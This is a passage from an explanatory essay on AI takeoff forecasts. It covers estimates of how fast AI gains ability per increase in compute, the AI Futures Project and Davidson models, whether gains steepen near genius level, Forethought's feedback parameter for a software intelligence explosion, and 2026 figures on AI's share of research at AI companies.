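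Greenblatt also considered evidence for larger gains. Brain size correlates weakly with IQ, and each SD of size corresponds to about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 SDs, so extending the correlation that far suggests a gain of six SDs in IQ, though he thought more realistic assumptions could halve the figure.

Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to beyond the best. Its total training computation grew less than threefold in that time, which suggests a gain of about four standard deviations (SDs) per tenfold increase in computation. Greenblatt cautions that comparing two moments in one run can make progress look faster than it is. He gives more weight to language models, but higher estimates like this one are part of why he guesses 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase once AI has automated its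 own research.

Greenblatt also doubts that SDs are the best unit near the top of the human range. In a profession of two million people, going from two to three SDs above the median moves someone from about 50,000th place to 2,700th, and the next SD moves them to 63rd. He therefore considers another rule, under which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI's rank 20-fold. To get from 1,000th place to first, AI would need about 1.3 tenfold increases if each added 1.2 SDs, but 2.3 under the rank rule. He thinks the rank rule may work better around the best humans and SDs work better above them. If so, AI's progress in SDs would slow slightly just before it passed the best humans.

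### A wide gap and a fast takeoff

Tom Davidson, who models takeoff, built a 2023 model, explained by Astral Codex Ten, that estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He forecast that AI would cross this wide gap quickly.

Davidson considered the argument that the narrow human range implies a fast takeoff. Judging by brain size and neuron counts, the difference between dumb and smart people amounts to less than a tenfold increase in compute, so if the least able people can do 20% of jobs, AI that can do the same might need very little extra compute to do the rest. But AI could already write better essays than many people without being able to do their jobs. GPT-4 also had about 100 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the improvement seemed smaller than the difference between doing 20% and 100% of jobs.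 Davidson's final estimate was that going from 20% to 100% would take between 10 and a billion times as much compute, most likely about 10,000 times.

Even so, he expected AI to cross the gap in about three years and become superintelligent within another year. In his model, investment grows as AI becomes more impressive, and AI does more and more of the research. His forecast combines a wide gap with a fast pace, like the bottom-right cell of the invented example, but his takeoff takes years rather than days.

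### Extending human differences upwards

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses differences among people to estimate how much a smarter AI would speed up research. In its model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally becomes superintelligent. A superintelligence must be twice as far above the best humans as those humans are above the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. For example, if the best humans are four SDs above the median, a superintelligence must be twelve SDs above it. Under this definition, a wider human range puts superintelligence further away.

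The later stages depend mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. In the model, a researcher in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the median, gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Shockley's fiftyfold spread in output is much larger, but it reflected every skill involved in publishing, as well as luck.

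The model extends this pattern beyond the human range. If three SDs multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, then nine SDs multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. A researcher who discussed the model with its authors said he had no idea whether someone nine SDs above the median could find ideas that much better. The authors replied that the model puts an upper limit on research taste, so taste rises more slowly at high levels, and that multiplying by 3.7 for every three SDs is a good approximation around the human range.

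They also cited a survey with 12 responses, which suggested that each SD is worth about as much near the top of the human range as it is across the upper half. This weakly supports using the rule among human researchers. The survey can't show whether the rule holds nine SDs above the median, because no one has ever been that far above it.

In this model, larger differences among researchers lead to a faster takeoff, because AI gains standard deviations as effective compute grows, and each one improves research more if the best researchers are far better than ordinary ones. With the median settings, every doubling of effective compute brings 0.248 doublings of research taste. Because good ideas get harder to find, better taste alone would keep speeding up progress only if that figure were above 0.315. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the last.

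If top researchers were 5.3 times as good as the median instead of 3.7 times, and everything else stayed the same, the doublings would stop getting longer. At ten times as good, each doubling would take about 18% less time than the last. A modest disagreement about how much better the best researchers are, which nobody has measured well, can therefore change whether a forecast shows takeoff slowing down or speeding up.

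AI Futures Project based its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves on how fast AI had moved through the human range on various measures, so slower crossings in the past lead to a slower forecast. This uses the human range more directly than Yudkowsky's diagram does, because it starts from how fast AI moved rather than from how similar human brains are. It still assumes that research taste will improve in much the same way as the abilities researchers have measured.

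The group ran many simulations with different settings. In 38% of them, each doubling took less time than the last, even without more computing power or better coding. Eli Lifland's version gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and running the wider economy.

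In January 2026, the group corrected a comparison with its earlier forecast, which made the new model's takeoff slightly slower. The April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had calculated in December that automated coding would arrive in 2030 instead of 2034 if time horizons grew at a simple exponential rate, doubling about every four months. Faster growth in time horizons mainly affects when a takeoff would begin rather than how fast it would be, although simulations with early automation also tend to have fast takeoffs.

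Davidson has also tried to estimate how much research would speed up as AI researchers get smarter. His later model implied that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research about four times as fast. When he recalculated this using Greenblatt's estimate and a survey of researchers at AI companies, he got only 2.2 times. Over six tenfold increases, a factor of 2.2 compounds to a speedup of about 110 times, and a factor of four to about 4,100 times. He acknowledged that this was a big source of uncertainty.

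Greenblatt suggests a simpler method for use once AI has automated AI research. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, and automation then produces five years' worth of progress in one. AI would improve in that year by two and a half times the difference between the median and the best. If going from the median to the best had taken five years, AI would improve by only that difference. Forecasters first have to subtract any speed-up from AI's help during that earlier period, or they count it twice.

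### Whether gains steepen near genius level

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small increases in intelligence start to matter much more around Einstein's level. In 1905, while working full-time at a patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain hadn't had three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor's. On this view, a slight change to a mind at this level can greatly increase its abilities, even without self-improvement. AI could therefore progress steadily to the level of a very good physicist and then suddenly leap ahead.

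Famous discoveries are a poor measure of ability, however, because the first person to make one gets nearly all the credit. Suppose Einstein needed five years to solve a problem and the next-best physicist would have needed six. Einstein would be only 20% faster, but he would get the credit. A commenter similarly argued that Einstein's achievements show how far ahead of other people he was but almost nothing about the absolute effects of intelligence.

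Another commenter thought Einstein had made the easy discoveries, because there have been few comparable breakthroughs since, even though there are many more scientists. Someone else replied that Einstein's advantage may have been creativity and a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, traits that could still be rare.

The objection that matters most for AI resembles Christiano's point that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Small adjustments might make a human brain much better at physics because evolution never tuned it for physics, whereas developers already train AI for abstract reasoning. That lack of tuning seems to explain Einstein's ability better than a general threshold at genius level does.

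Greenblatt's view is more moderate. He doesn't expect the value of extra ability to fall off immediately above the best AI researchers, because they seem so much more productive than ordinary ones. But he thinks it could fall sharply a little further up, where there are no human examples.

### When AI improves AI

An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a hypothetical example that has a fixed number of computers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers.

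| | Papers needed for each doubling | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, then 6, then 18 | 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months |
| Progress explodes | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months |

Progress slows down if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much work as the last, and accelerates if it takes less than twice as much. In the second row, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop its growth before then.

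Forethought summarizes the condition in one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in the first year. A feedback loop too weak to keep progress accelerating could therefore still produce a year of very rapid progress.

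Epoch AI's central estimates of *r*, which Forethought cites, range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The figure for image recognition, which Forethought considers more relevant to advanced AI, is 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates measure effort by the number of researchers and mostly come from periods when computers were also improving. If researchers had no additional computers for experiments, *r* might well be lower.

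Waiting for experiments and training runs can also slow AI researchers down. Davidson's 2023 model could include 100 million AI researchers, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Sceptics think the first few thousand would do all the useful work available, leaving the rest idle until a training run finished or a new chip factory opened. Forethought replies that better algorithms could also speed up experiments and training runs. That would help with software but do little to speed up factory construction.

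*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the rest of the economy to the calculation. Automated research raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent it if automation spread quickly enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which AI companies haven't reached.

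None of these conditions involves the width of the human range. The width mainly affects timing, because strong feedback begins only once AI is good enough to replace human researchers. A wide range could delay an intelligence explosion without weakening it.

### Feedback at AI companies in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight other economists, distinguishes feedback from self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback occurs whenever a technology helps improve itself, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can speed up its own progress without growth in human labour or training compute. The economists find that current feedback loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) complain that conflicting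 definitions of "recursive self-improvement" have caused a lot of confusion.

AI companies' own figures show rapid growth in the use of AI for research. OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison guesses that the rise began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. The chart does not show how much faster their research went.

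*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person at Anthropic had risen eightfold by 2026, and that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. Progress did not necessarily rise eightfold too, because some of the extra code may be worth little, and researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect on research more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, but it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% figure is less reliable than an outside measurement would be.

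Those two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real speed-up could be larger, unless researchers spend the time they save waiting for experiments.
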